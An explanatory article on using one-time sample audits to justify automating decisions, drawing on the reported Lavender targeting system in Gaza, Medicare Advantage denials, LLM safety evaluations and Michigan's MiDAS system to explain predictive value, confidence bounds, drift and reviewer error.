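# One-time sample audits as a basis for automating decisions at scale

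## What a sample audit is asked to prove

A one-time sample audit is a single check of a sample of a system's decisions, used to justify automating later ones. An auditor draws some cases the system has already decided, works out the right answer for each by hand, and counts the system's mistakes. If there are few enough, the organization stops reviewing individual cases and acts on the system's output. A bank might do this with software that screens payments for fraud, or a hospital with software that reads scans. The approach is attractive because a few people can check 300 cases in days, while checking every case would cancel the cost savings from automation.

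In October 2023 the Israeli army reportedly used an audit of this kind to approve Lavender, a system that rates residents of Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. The army disputes the account.

### The reported approval of Lavender

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, broke the story for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its sister publication Local Call. The AI Incident Database's *'Lavender' and 'The Gospel' AI Systems Reportedly Used in Gaza Targeting Operations* reproduces most of the article. Abraham's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and dealt first-hand with AI-generated targets. They said that Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. According to their account, about two weeks into the war, intelligence personnel checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that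 it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without individual review.

From that point, the sources said, officers had to treat a Lavender selection more or less as an order. Nobody required them to ask why the machine had picked someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was a man. Another user explained that under the protocol, you might not be sure the machine was right about a given person, but "you know that statistically it's fine".

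Four of the sources put the number of people flagged at about 37,000. B. called that the peak and said the number changed all the time. On days when targets ran out, he said, officers attacked at a lower threshold. The army also changed its definition of "Hamas operative", and when it used a broader one, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

The army rejects most of this. The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. A later army statement, published in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), names Lavender and describes a rules-based tool that recommends whom an intelligence officer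 should look into. The two descriptions of the software are hard to reconcile, though in both a human makes the decision.

Noah Sylvia wrote in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that nobody can fully gauge the officers' claims without access to the army's systems. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, had its own sources for parts of the story, including Lavender's scoring and a loosening of human checks early in the war. The audit has weaker support. Ynet also reported random sampling and 90% accuracy, but it took the story from the Guardian. +972 had shared its accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted, so Ynet's report rests on the same testimony as +972's.

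Abraham's sources also disagree about timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two of the war, so an approval granted two weeks in would have had little effect on it. Another said that the list of people to track and bomb grew a few weeks later to include everyone Lavender had marked. So it is unclear how many strikes relied on the audit. The witnesses also remain anonymous. Abraham's later documentary, the subject of +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), draws on 24 soldiers whose identities the directors conceal. Still, the officers describe the ordinary reasoning of a sample audit, and one can examine it without settling every fact.

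### What the 90% measures

The officers describe Lavender as a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two groups, here militants and everyone else. Most classifiers first compute a score. Lavender's runs from 1 to 100 and expresses how likely a person is to be a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a 2023 presentation in which an Israeli intelligence officer described a tool that the organization believes is Lavender or a closely related system. That tool learns from a list of people already under suspicion and a much larger group of unlabeled people, and it looks for people in the second group who resemble those in the first.

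Someone has to pick a threshold before a classifier's scores can be used to decide cases. The classifier flags every case that scores at or above the threshold, meaning it marks the case as positive (fraud, disease, target). According to Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers were responsible for setting Lavender's threshold.

To decide whether a flag was right, the auditor needs a reference standard, which is the procedure whose verdict counts as the truth. In the Lavender audit, this was the judgement of the intelligence personnel who reviewed the sample. It is less clear exactly what they were judging, because Abraham describes it as affiliation with Hamas in one place and membership in its military wing in another, and those are different groups of people. Comparing the classifier's decision with the truth gives four possible outcomes. The table fills in those that can be calculated from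 the reported figures, assuming 37,000 flagged people and an error rate of exactly 10%.

| | Truly a militant | Truly not a militant |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive: 33,300 | False positive: 3,700 |
| **Not flagged** | False negative: unknown | True negative: unknown |

A false positive is a case wrongly flagged, and a false negative is a case wrongly left unflagged. The bottom row covers more than 2.2 million of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The reported sample included none of them, because the checkers drew it from people Lavender had already selected. The 90% is therefore a positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, rather than a measure of the system's overall accuracy.

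Three other measures need the bottom row. The base rate (prevalence, in medicine) is the share of all cases that are truly positive. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it leaves unflagged. Suppose, for illustration, that 50,000 of the 2.3 million residents were militants, a base rate of about 2.2%. Lavender would have flagged 33,300 of the 50,000, a sensitivity of 67%, and wrongly flagged 3,700 of the 2.25 million others, a specificity of 99.8%. If there were 100,000 militants instead, sensitivity would drop to 33% and specificity would barely change. An audit of flagged people would find that 90% were militants in both cases, so it could not show which base rate was correct.

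The positive predictive value is at least the relevant figure of the four for someone deciding whether to bomb the people on a list. A hospital screening for cancer would care a great deal about the cases its software missed, and an audit of only the flagged scans would not find them.

### From the sample to the whole list

To approve automation based on the 90% figure, the army had to infer that the figure would also hold for everyone on the current list, for people flagged later, and for the system as used in practice. The first inference is statistically sound if the sample was drawn at random, as the officers say it was.

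Abraham gives the sample size only as several hundred. If it was 300 and 30 were wrong, the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one random sample to the next, is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 300, or about 1.7 percentage points. Roughly two standard errors either way gives a range of 6.6% to 13.4%, and a slightly better method for proportions gives about 7% to 14%. This is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that if one repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true error rate. For 37,000 people, a rate of 7% to 14% means between 2,600 and 5,200 wrongly flagged.

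The top of that range is an upper confidence bound, the highest true error rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence. Before the audit, a cautious organization sets an error limit, the highest error rate at which it will allow automation. It then compares the upper bound with that limit, rather than the observed 10%, because a sample can understate the true error rate. If the true rate on the list were 12%, about one in six samples of 300 would still contain 30 mistakes or fewer. In Abraham's account, the army found the 10% result acceptable, but nothing in his account suggests a limit that the sample could have failed to meet.

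Multiplying by 37,000 also assumes that the army applied the result to the same list the checkers sampled. B. described 37,000 as the peak size of a list that grew and shrank as the threshold and the definition changed. If the list reached that size after the audit, by adding people with lower scores, the interval applies only to the earlier, shorter list, which probably had a lower error rate.

Sampling error is the easiest source of doubt to reduce. Checking 3,000 cases and finding the same share of mistakes would narrow the interval to about 9% to 11%, but it would not strengthen the other two inferences.

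### From the current list to later cases

The age of an audit's evidence is the time between the audited decisions and the decisions the audit is used to authorize. It grows every day that the organization relies on the same audit. Age is harmless if nothing changes, but it can become a problem when there is drift, which is change over time in the cases, or in how they relate to the truth, while the system stays the same.

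Lavender shows unusually clearly how drift could happen. The Washington Post's sources said that frequent changes of address and phone number could raise a person's score. In peacetime, such changes might be a fair sign that someone has something to hide. But on October 13, 2023, the army ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours, and by the time of Abraham's article almost the whole population of the Strip had been displaced. One of his sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war because they lose them or give them to a friend or a wife. Nearly everyone now had a trait that had once set militants apart. An audit in late October could have caught only the beginning of this change. No public evidence shows whether Lavender's error rate rose afterwards, and the system's operators may have adjusted for it.

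The army could have checked again whether the 90% figure still held. Sylvia saw no indication that it corrected its models while they were in use or tried to learn from its strikes. He argued that without such feedback, a model repeats its errors and can get worse as drift builds up. He also pointed to +972's claim that the army had stopped assessing damage after strikes on junior militants. If that is right, the army gave up the most direct evidence it could have had on whether the figure was still accurate.

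### From the system as tested to the system as used

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks that the army's account and the officers' account may both be largely true. His article *Expedient or Reckless?* suggests that the army describes what its tools were for and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe what people did with the tools under pressure. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment under the article that Elliott had taken anonymous testimony at face value, and that the facts could as reasonably be read as showing an army using technology to comply with the law. If Elliott is right, what passed the audit differed in several respects from what was used afterwards, even if nobody changed the code.

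The largest difference is the role of the human analyst. While Lavender was an auxiliary tool, an analyst reviewed its suggestions and could catch a wrong flag before it led to a strike. If analysts caught eight of every ten wrong flags (an invented figure), 740 of 3,700 false positives would get through, and about 2% of the approved targets would be wrong. Without the analysts, that share would return to 10%, even though the classifier performed exactly as before. The audit measured the error rate of the list, but the approval removed the human review that had made that rate tolerable.

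The Washington Post reported that this removal was gradual and uneven. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, but two people said it cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained colleagues attacked people with no corroboration. But the Post also reported that vetting a recommended target could take from three minutes to five hours, much longer than B.'s 20 seconds. Practice evidently varied between units, so no single error rate describes the resulting decisions.

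The threshold also varied. B. described lowering it on slow days, and The National quoted Chris Daniels, a former British army officer with Israeli military contacts, as saying that officers might want a probability of 95% for a low-value target but accept 60% for a high-value one. Daniels's account is second-hand and fits poorly with Abraham's picture of junior targets getting the least scrutiny. But an error rate measured at one threshold does not apply at another, because a lower threshold adds people to whom the classifier assigns a lower probability.

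Finally, a flag was only the first step in a process that ended in an air strike. Abraham's sources said that the army followed flagged men through their phones, used other software to learn when they had come home, and bombed the house. B. said that the most common mistake arose when a Hamas target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, who was then bombed at home with his family. A check can correctly find that a named man belongs to Hamas even though someone else has his phone. The officers also said that the intended target was sometimes not in the house.

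## Defining an error and setting the limit

An error rate is the number of wrong decisions divided by the number of decisions checked. Before an audit starts, someone has to settle what must be true for a decision to be correct, who judges whether it is true, which decisions go into the total, and whether all errors count the same. These choices can change the result more than sampling error does. An organization that makes them after seeing the data may be able to choose a definition under which its system passes.

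### What the decision asserts

Medicare is the US public health insurance program mainly for older people, and private insurers run the branch called Medicare Advantage. These insurers require prior authorization for many services, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. When they deny a request, they are asserting that it does not meet the coverage rules, but there can be more than one set of rules.

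*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general, used a random sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. The report estimated that 13% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's own rules. One common cause was that insurers had added criteria, such as requiring an x-ray before a more advanced scan. Those denials were correct by the insurers' criteria, and government guidance at the time did not settle whether insurers could apply them, so the 13% depends partly on which rules define an error. Lavender's 90% accuracy figure has the same problem, because the Israeli army changed its definition of "Hamas operative."

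The definition of an error matters just as much when the system is a language model. For *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent 90 prompts from a safety benchmark to several models, 100 times each, and had another language model label every response. Some responses were harmful, some failed to refuse a harmful request outright, and some were gibberish. The table shows how often two small models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, failed under three definitions of failure.

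| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: harmful responses | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Medium: harmful responses and failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Broad: all of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

With an error limit of 6%, Gemma's measured rate would pass only under the strict definition, while GPT-OSS's would fail only under the broad one. The label for failing to refuse accounts for 14 of Gemma's 19.5 percentage points. That label covers both partial help with a harmful request and responses that only suggest an alternative without clearly refusing. A company worried about users getting dangerous help might want to count only the partial help.

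### Which decisions and errors to count

The inspector general's 13% is a share of denials. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 5% of all prior authorization requests. If 13% of those denials were wrong, wrong denials made up about 0.65% of all requests. An insurer could truthfully publish either number, but a patient whose request was denied needs the 13%. Neither number includes wrong approvals, because the sample contained only denials.

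Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to forecast about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma under the broad definition. The forecast holds only for queries like the 90 test prompts, which came from a list of safety risks, while ordinary users mostly ask about other things.

A simple count also gives gibberish the same weight as instructions for a crime. The alternative is to weight each error by the harm it does. Suppose an insurer tests two systems on 1,000 requests each. System A wrongly denies 10 and wrongly approves 40, while System B wrongly denies 30 and wrongly approves 10. A makes 50 errors and B makes 40. But if a wrong denial does $5,000 of harm and a wrong approval wastes $1,000, A's errors cost $90,000 and B's cost $160,000. The weights are value judgements, so it helps to publish the raw counts too and let other people apply their own weights.

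### When the checkers make mistakes

So far the reference standard has been right by assumption. In practice reviewers overlook some errors and object to some decisions that were correct. Two numbers describe how well they do. The detection rate is the share of wrong decisions to which they object, and the false-objection rate is the share of correct decisions to which they object. The rate they report mixes the two:

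measured rate = detection rate × true error rate + false-objection rate × (1 − true error rate)

Solving for the true error rate gives the correction:

true error rate = (measured rate − false-objection rate) / (detection rate − false-objection rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers.

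Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors, wrongly object to 2% of correct decisions, and report an error rate of 10%. The true rate is (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or about 11.8%. In 1,000 decisions, that is about 118 errors. The reviewers catch 82 of them and miss 36. They also object to 18 correct decisions, which brings their total to 100 objections.

The correction can raise or lower the reported error rate. If the same reviewers had reported 3%, the true rate would be about 1.5%, because most of their objections would have been mistaken. If they had reported 1%, the formula would give a negative number. That can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the assumed false-objection rate is too high.

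The correction also makes the result less certain. For the earlier sample of 300 with 30 errors, the range widens from 6.6%–13.4% to 6.8%–16.8%, even if the 70% and the 2% are exactly right. Usually they are estimates. An auditor can get them by giving reviewers cases that a slower, better method, such as a panel of specialists, has already settled. If the reviewers catch 35 of 50 known errors, their detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, and the corrected error rate anywhere from 15% down to 10%, before allowing for sampling error in the audit itself.

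*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If reviewers catch 30% of errors and object to 10% of correct decisions, the denominator is 0.20, so a change of one percentage point in the measured rate moves the corrected rate by five points. With such reviewers, money is better spent finding better reviewers than checking more cases.

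### How reviewers reach their verdicts

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may trust it too much and look for reasons to agree with it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Suppose this bias lowers the detection rate in the example from 70% to 40% and the false-objection rate from 2% to 1%. With a true error rate of 11.8%, the reviewers would report an error rate of 5.6% instead of 10%, although the system had not improved.

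The remedy is to have reviewers decide each case from the original material and compare their answers with the machine's afterwards. This takes longer, and the reviewers have to see the whole file, without the machine's summary or selection of evidence.

Having two people review each case independently gives some idea of how reliable they are, but the percentage of cases on which they agree can overstate their reliability. If each objects to 10% of decisions at random, they will still agree 82% of the time, mostly because both accept the decision. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two reviewers each object to 10% of decisions and agree on 90% of cases, their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, and each shares only half of the other's objections.

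If two reviewers check the same cases, a senior reviewer can settle their disagreements. If each catches 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, at least one of them will notice 91%. The real gain is probably smaller, because errors that are hard for one person to see tend to be hard for the other. High agreement therefore does not show that the reviewers are right. They may have had the same training, or the same document may be missing from both copies of the file. Low agreement may mean that the reviewers are careless or that the rules do not give a single answer, in which case there is no true error rate to estimate.

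### Language models as graders

Language models can grade far more cases than people can. Broadwater used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to label 72,620 responses and checked 100 of them by hand. If 10% of responses are failures, a random 100 will contain only about ten, which is too few to establish a detection rate. Broadwater does not treat the labels as equivalent to expert judgement and recommends a further check of the boundary between safe responses and failures to refuse, which has the most influence on Gemma's result.

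A grader can also share the weaknesses of the model it grades, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. It would then miss the errors the model is most likely to make. The correction formula can account for this only if someone measures the grader's detection rate on that model's errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing the measured rates for another model requires assuming that the grader performs equally well on both.

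The paper also describes a method, PPI++, that treats the human verdicts as the truth and uses the grader to refine the estimate based on them. Suppose people check 200 responses and find 12% wrong. The grader flags 11% of the same 200 as wrong, but only 9% of the full 10,000. The sample seems to contain slightly too many failures, so the estimate moves down. It falls by the full two points to 10% if the auditor trusts the grader, or by less if the grader is poor.

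### Why successful appeals are not an error rate

An organization that has never audited its decisions may still know how many were appealed and how many of those it reversed. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a federal lawsuit in Minnesota, patients and their families accuse the insurer of using an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off care after hospital stays. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth knew the model had a 90% error rate.

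The figure rests on an allegation that over 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by a judge. This makes sense only as a share of appealed denials, because the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and a denial that nobody appeals normally stands. The 0.2% is poorly supported, because the complaint's footnote cites a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth denies the allegations and says that the 90% figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. The court has dismissed most of the original claims, and as of September 2026 it had not certified the case as a class action.

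People who appeal are more likely to have a strong case, a doctor willing to help, or a lot of money at stake, so they are not a random sample. The inspector general's June 2026 report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. For naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict, the overturn rate was 97%.

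Since 18% of denials were appealed and 95% of those appeals succeeded, appeals reversed about 17% of all denials and upheld about 1%. Nobody appealed the other 82%. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of wrong denials could be anything from 17% to 99%. The inspector general reasonably took the overturn rate as a reason to worry about the denials that nobody appealed, but the rate doesn't show how many of them were wrong.

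The share of denials overturned on appeal can be much higher than the error rate in a random sample. Insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed in 2014–2016, while 13% of denials in the inspector general's random sample from 2019 were wrong. The years differ, but the error rate is unlikely to have fallen that much. Success on appeal also varies widely by service. In June 2024, the same 19 insurers that overturned 95% of appealed nursing-facility denials overturned only 36% of those for long-term care hospitals, according to *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a companion report.

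A reversal also does not always mean the first decision was wrong. The health policy organization KFF points out in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that the original request may have lacked a required document. The denial would then have been correct given what was in the file, though the patient still had to wait. Whether to count it as an error depends on whether the audit is meant to assess the decision-maker or the whole process.

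To find the error rate, someone would need to check a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. UnitedHealth's latest internal review examined how the company develops its medical policies but not how it applies them, so it included no such check (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*). The lawsuit may produce better evidence, because in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of documents. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes them as covering the company's AI-driven claims processes.

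### How high to set the limit

An error limit should reflect what errors cost and what it would cost to avoid them. Suppose that reviewing a case by hand costs $10, that a wrong decision does $500 of harm, and that human reviewers get 4% of cases wrong. Human review then costs $10 plus 4% of $500, or $30 per case. Automation costs the machine's error rate times $500, ignoring the small cost of running it. The two are equal at an error rate of 6%. In general:

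error limit = human error rate + (cost of review / harm per error)

If a wrong decision does $50,000 of harm instead, the limit falls to 4.02%. The more harm an error does, the closer the limit comes to the human error rate, because the money saved on review becomes trivial in comparison. An organization can therefore set different limits for different cases, automating small claims while leaving decisions about surgery to people.

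The formula gives a sensible answer only if it includes everyone's losses. An insurer saves the $10, while the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong denial. Medicare Advantage insurers receive a fixed amount per patient, and the HHS Office of Inspector General warned that this can give them an incentive to deny care. An insurer that counted only its own losses would choose a limit that was much too high.

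### The comparison with human error

The case for considering human error when setting the limit is that people already make mistakes. If they get 8% of cases wrong and a machine gets 5% wrong, requiring a 2% error rate before automating keeps the less accurate system in place. In the inspector general's 2019 sample, 18% of the payment denials were for claims that met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's billing rules. Most of those denials came from human mistakes in manual review, such as overlooking a document, and from faults in the insurers' software.

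The 18% covers only denials and mixes people's mistakes with software faults, so it is not a human error rate. In a fair comparison, people and the machine would decide the same cases, and the same independent reviewers would check both using the same definition of an error. If the reviewers are the staff the machine would replace, they will tend to share their colleagues' mistakes and make the human error rate look too low. The comparison should also use the process that automation would replace. If people currently correct a machine's suggestions, the relevant human error rate is the one they achieve with that machine's help.

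Even a fair comparison of averages doesn't show how errors cluster. If 10,000 decisions each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the number of errors will almost always fall between about 450 and 550. But a fault in one piece of software can produce almost no errors for months and then thousands in a day. It can also make a second opinion useless, since someone who applies again to the same system will probably get the same answer, whereas a patient whom one doctor misjudges can see another. Broadwater's forecasts assume independent failures for simplicity, and the paper cautions that correlation would make its uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

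Human errors can be correlated too. The insurers' extra criteria led staff to repeatedly deny the same kinds of request. A shared fault can also be easier to repair because, if someone notices it, one correction fixes every later case. So correlation is a stronger argument for capping the damage one fault can do than for rejecting automation outright.

The other objection is that the machine's errors may fall on different people. Suppose a machine lowers the overall error rate from 8% to 5%, but raises it from 8% to 20% for a group that makes up a tenth of the cases. Everyone else's rate falls to about 3.3%, so the group's increase is hidden in the average. The inspector general found a large difference between groups in denials, though not necessarily in errors. In June 2024, insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from nursing home residents and 11%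 of those from everyone else. The overall rate was 12%, so residents must have made up only a few percent of requests.

An organization can require the machine to do at least as well as people for each important group. This is stricter than a single limit, and the audit needs enough checked cases from each group to show whether the machine meets it. It also forces a choice that a limit on the average avoids, because it could block a system that would leave one group worse off but spare many more people from errors than it would harm.

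## Allowing for the base rate

Once an organization has set an error limit, it has to decide which measured rate to compare with it. A classifier's flags can be mostly right in one population and mostly wrong in another because the base rates differ, even if its error rates on positives and on negatives are the same in both. When positives are rare, wrongly flagging a small fraction of the negatives can produce more false flags than correct ones.

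### From sensitivity and specificity to predictive value

Suppose a bank screens 100,000 payments, of which 1% are fraudulent, with a classifier that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 frauds. It also flags 1% of the 99,000 legitimate payments, which is another 990. Only 900 of the 1,890 flags are right, a positive predictive value of 48%. In general:

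positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all cases that the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator is the share it flags, correctly or not. The table applies the formula to the same classifier at three base rates.

| Base rate | Frauds flagged | Legitimate payments flagged | Positive predictive value | Accuracy on all payments | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
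|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% | 98.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 98.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

Odds make the calculation quicker. A flag multiplies the odds of fraud by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 90 for this classifier. At a base rate of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 before the flag and 90 to 99 after it. At a base rate of 0.1%, they are 1 to 999 before the flag and 90 to 999 after it, so a flagged payment is still probably legitimate.

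When positives are rare, predictive value depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. At a base rate of 0.1%, raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift the predictive value only from 8% to 9%, while raising the specificity to 99.9% would lift it to 47%. All these figures assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in each population. They may differ, for example, if fraud is cruder and easier to spot where it is common.

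### Samples of flagged cases and samples of all cases

If an auditor checks 300 of the 1,890 flagged payments, about 143 will turn out to be fraudulent. This directly estimates the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct. The auditor doesn't need to know the base rate, because it already affects the mix of cases among the flagged payments. For the same reason, the estimate holds only at that base rate. If fraud became ten times rarer, the positive predictive value would drop to 8%, even with the same software.

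As with the reported check on Lavender, a sample of flagged cases provides no information about missed ones. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that selects some items for review and sets the rest aside. Suppose an auditor calculates an upper limit on the number of missed positives from checks of flagged cases alone. In a second population with identical flagged cases, but where every unflagged case is positive, the auditor would see the same evidence and report the same limit. To be valid there, the limit would have to be as large as the whole unflagged pool. Checking more flagged cases doesn't help, but outside information can. If the bank somehow knew that 1,000 payments were fraudulent, finding 900 would imply that it had missed 100.

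Sampling from all cases avoids this blind spot but creates another problem if the auditor reports only overall accuracy. At a base rate of 1%, the example classifier, which catches nine frauds in ten, classifies about 98.9% of payments correctly, while a program that flags nothing classifies about 99% correctly. A bank choosing by accuracy alone would therefore pick the program that catches no fraud. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 300 payments has a 74% chance of containing no fraud, so the audit would measure little except specificity.

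### Estimating missed cases

Missed positives are all in the unflagged pool, so the direct way to estimate their number is to check a random sample of that pool. The share of unflagged cases that are truly positive is called the false omission rate. It is easy to confuse with the share of positives that the classifier misses, but the two can be very different.

Suppose a bank's classifier screens 10 million payments and flags 10,000, and the bank confirms 6,000 of those as frauds. If one in 1,000 of the other 9.99 million payments is fraudulent, the classifier has missed 9,990 frauds. Its false omission rate is 0.1%, but it has missed 62% of all frauds.

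A small sample would probably not reveal this, because 300 unflagged payments would include no fraud about three times in four. When a sample of n cases contains no positives, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false omission rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 1% for 300 cases. In a pool this large, that bound is consistent with up to about 99,000 missed frauds. To show with 95% confidence that it had missed fewer frauds than it caught, the bank would have to check about 5,000 unflagged payments and find no fraud.

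Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give bounds that are valid for samples of any size, including those with few or no positives, where the usual normal approximation works badly. For a fixed pool, the method finds the largest number of missed positives that would still leave a reasonable chance, such as 2.5%, of seeing as few in the sample as the auditor did. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's worked example, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review, and the auditor checks 300 of the 70,000 it left out. The result is sensitive to single cases:

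| Relevant sentences found in the 300 | Upper bound on relevant sentences missed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 853 |
| 1 | 1,287 |
| 2 | 1,668 |

To turn a bound on misses into one on sensitivity, the auditor also needs to know how many positives the filter caught. In the example, 100 of 500 selected sentences are relevant, so at least 4,983 of the 30,000 are. If the other sample contained no misses, the sensitivity is at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85%. With two misses, this lower bound falls to 75%. Each of the two bounds, on positives caught and on misses, has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence.

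The paper also proves that such guarantees require many checks. Suppose an auditor wants to rule out 100 or more missed positives in a pool of a million. A random sample of about 29,500 with no positives is enough for 95% confidence. Even a method that chooses each case in light of the previous ones needs at least 9,000 checks on average if it must also give the all-clear 95% of the time when the pool contains no positives. With fewer, the chance of missing all of 100 positives scattered through the pool would be too high. The required number of checks is proportional to the size of the pool and inversely proportional to the number of misses the auditor will tolerate.

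These guarantees hold only if the organization fixes the classifier and its threshold before anyone looks at the audit results. If the auditor finds two missed frauds and the bank lowers the threshold to catch them, the bank needs a fresh sample to certify the new version.

The basic bounds also assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If reviewers are sure to recognize at least 70% of positives, dividing the bound by 0.7 corrects for the ones they overlook, so 853 possible misses become about 1,220. Wrong objections raise the bound, which is safe but can make it too high to be useful. With a false omission rate of 0.1%, 3,000 unflagged payments would include about three frauds. Reviewers who mistake 1% of legitimate payments for fraud would report another 30. A second, more careful look at those 33 payments takes little time and removes most of the wrong objections.

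### Enriched samples

Because a random sample contains few rare positives, auditors often use an enriched sample, in which positives are deliberately over-represented. A bank might test its classifier on 500 known frauds and 500 legitimate payments. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the classifier would flag 450 of the frauds and five of the legitimate payments. Auditors can estimate sensitivity and specificity directly from this sample, but not the predictive value among ordinary payments. In the sample, 99% of flags are right because half the payments are frauds.

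To correct for this, the auditor weights each case by its class's share of all payments divided by that class's share of the sample. At a real base rate of 1%, each fraud gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and each legitimate payment a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The 450 correct flags then count as 9 and the five wrong ones as 9.9, which brings the predictive value back to 48%.

That 48% is much less certain than a test on 1,000 payments might suggest, because it depends on only five false positives. The actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, which puts the predictive value between about 28% and 74%, even if the sensitivity is exactly 90%. If the bank wants to predict how many flags will be right, adding legitimate payments to the test would help more than adding frauds.

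Weights cannot correct for unrepresentative positives. The easiest frauds to collect are those the bank has already caught, perhaps with an earlier version of the same classifier. A test on them measures how well the new version finds frauds that were easy to find before. For this reason, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari exclude such cases when they calculate sensitivity, unless the auditor can correct for how the cases were selected.

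An auditor can also sample more heavily where missed cases are more likely, without knowing in advance which ones are positive. Suppose 200,000 of the bank's 9.99 million unflagged payments scored just below the threshold. The auditor checks 1,000 of these and finds 20 frauds, then checks 5,000 of the remaining 9.79 million and finds three. Scaling up each group separately gives 4,000 missed frauds near the threshold and about 5,900 elsewhere, or 9,900 in total. Pooling the two samples, as if all 6,000 payments came from one random draw, would give about 38,000. To get an upper limit on the total, the auditor divides the permitted chance of error between the two groups, calculates an upper bound on the fraud rate in each, scales each bound to its group's size and adds the results.

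### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. A federal judge described the system's fixed rules in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (E.D. Mich. 2020). When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claim and an employer's records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer arrived within 10 days, or 14 for people who used paper mail, the rules required a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant denied any intent. The software had no means of determining intent. One plaintiff received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

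Some of the discrepancies were doubtful. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018) summarizes the plaintiffs' allegation that MiDAS averaged a person's earnings over a whole quarter. Someone who worked in January and truthfully claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have earned wages in both months.

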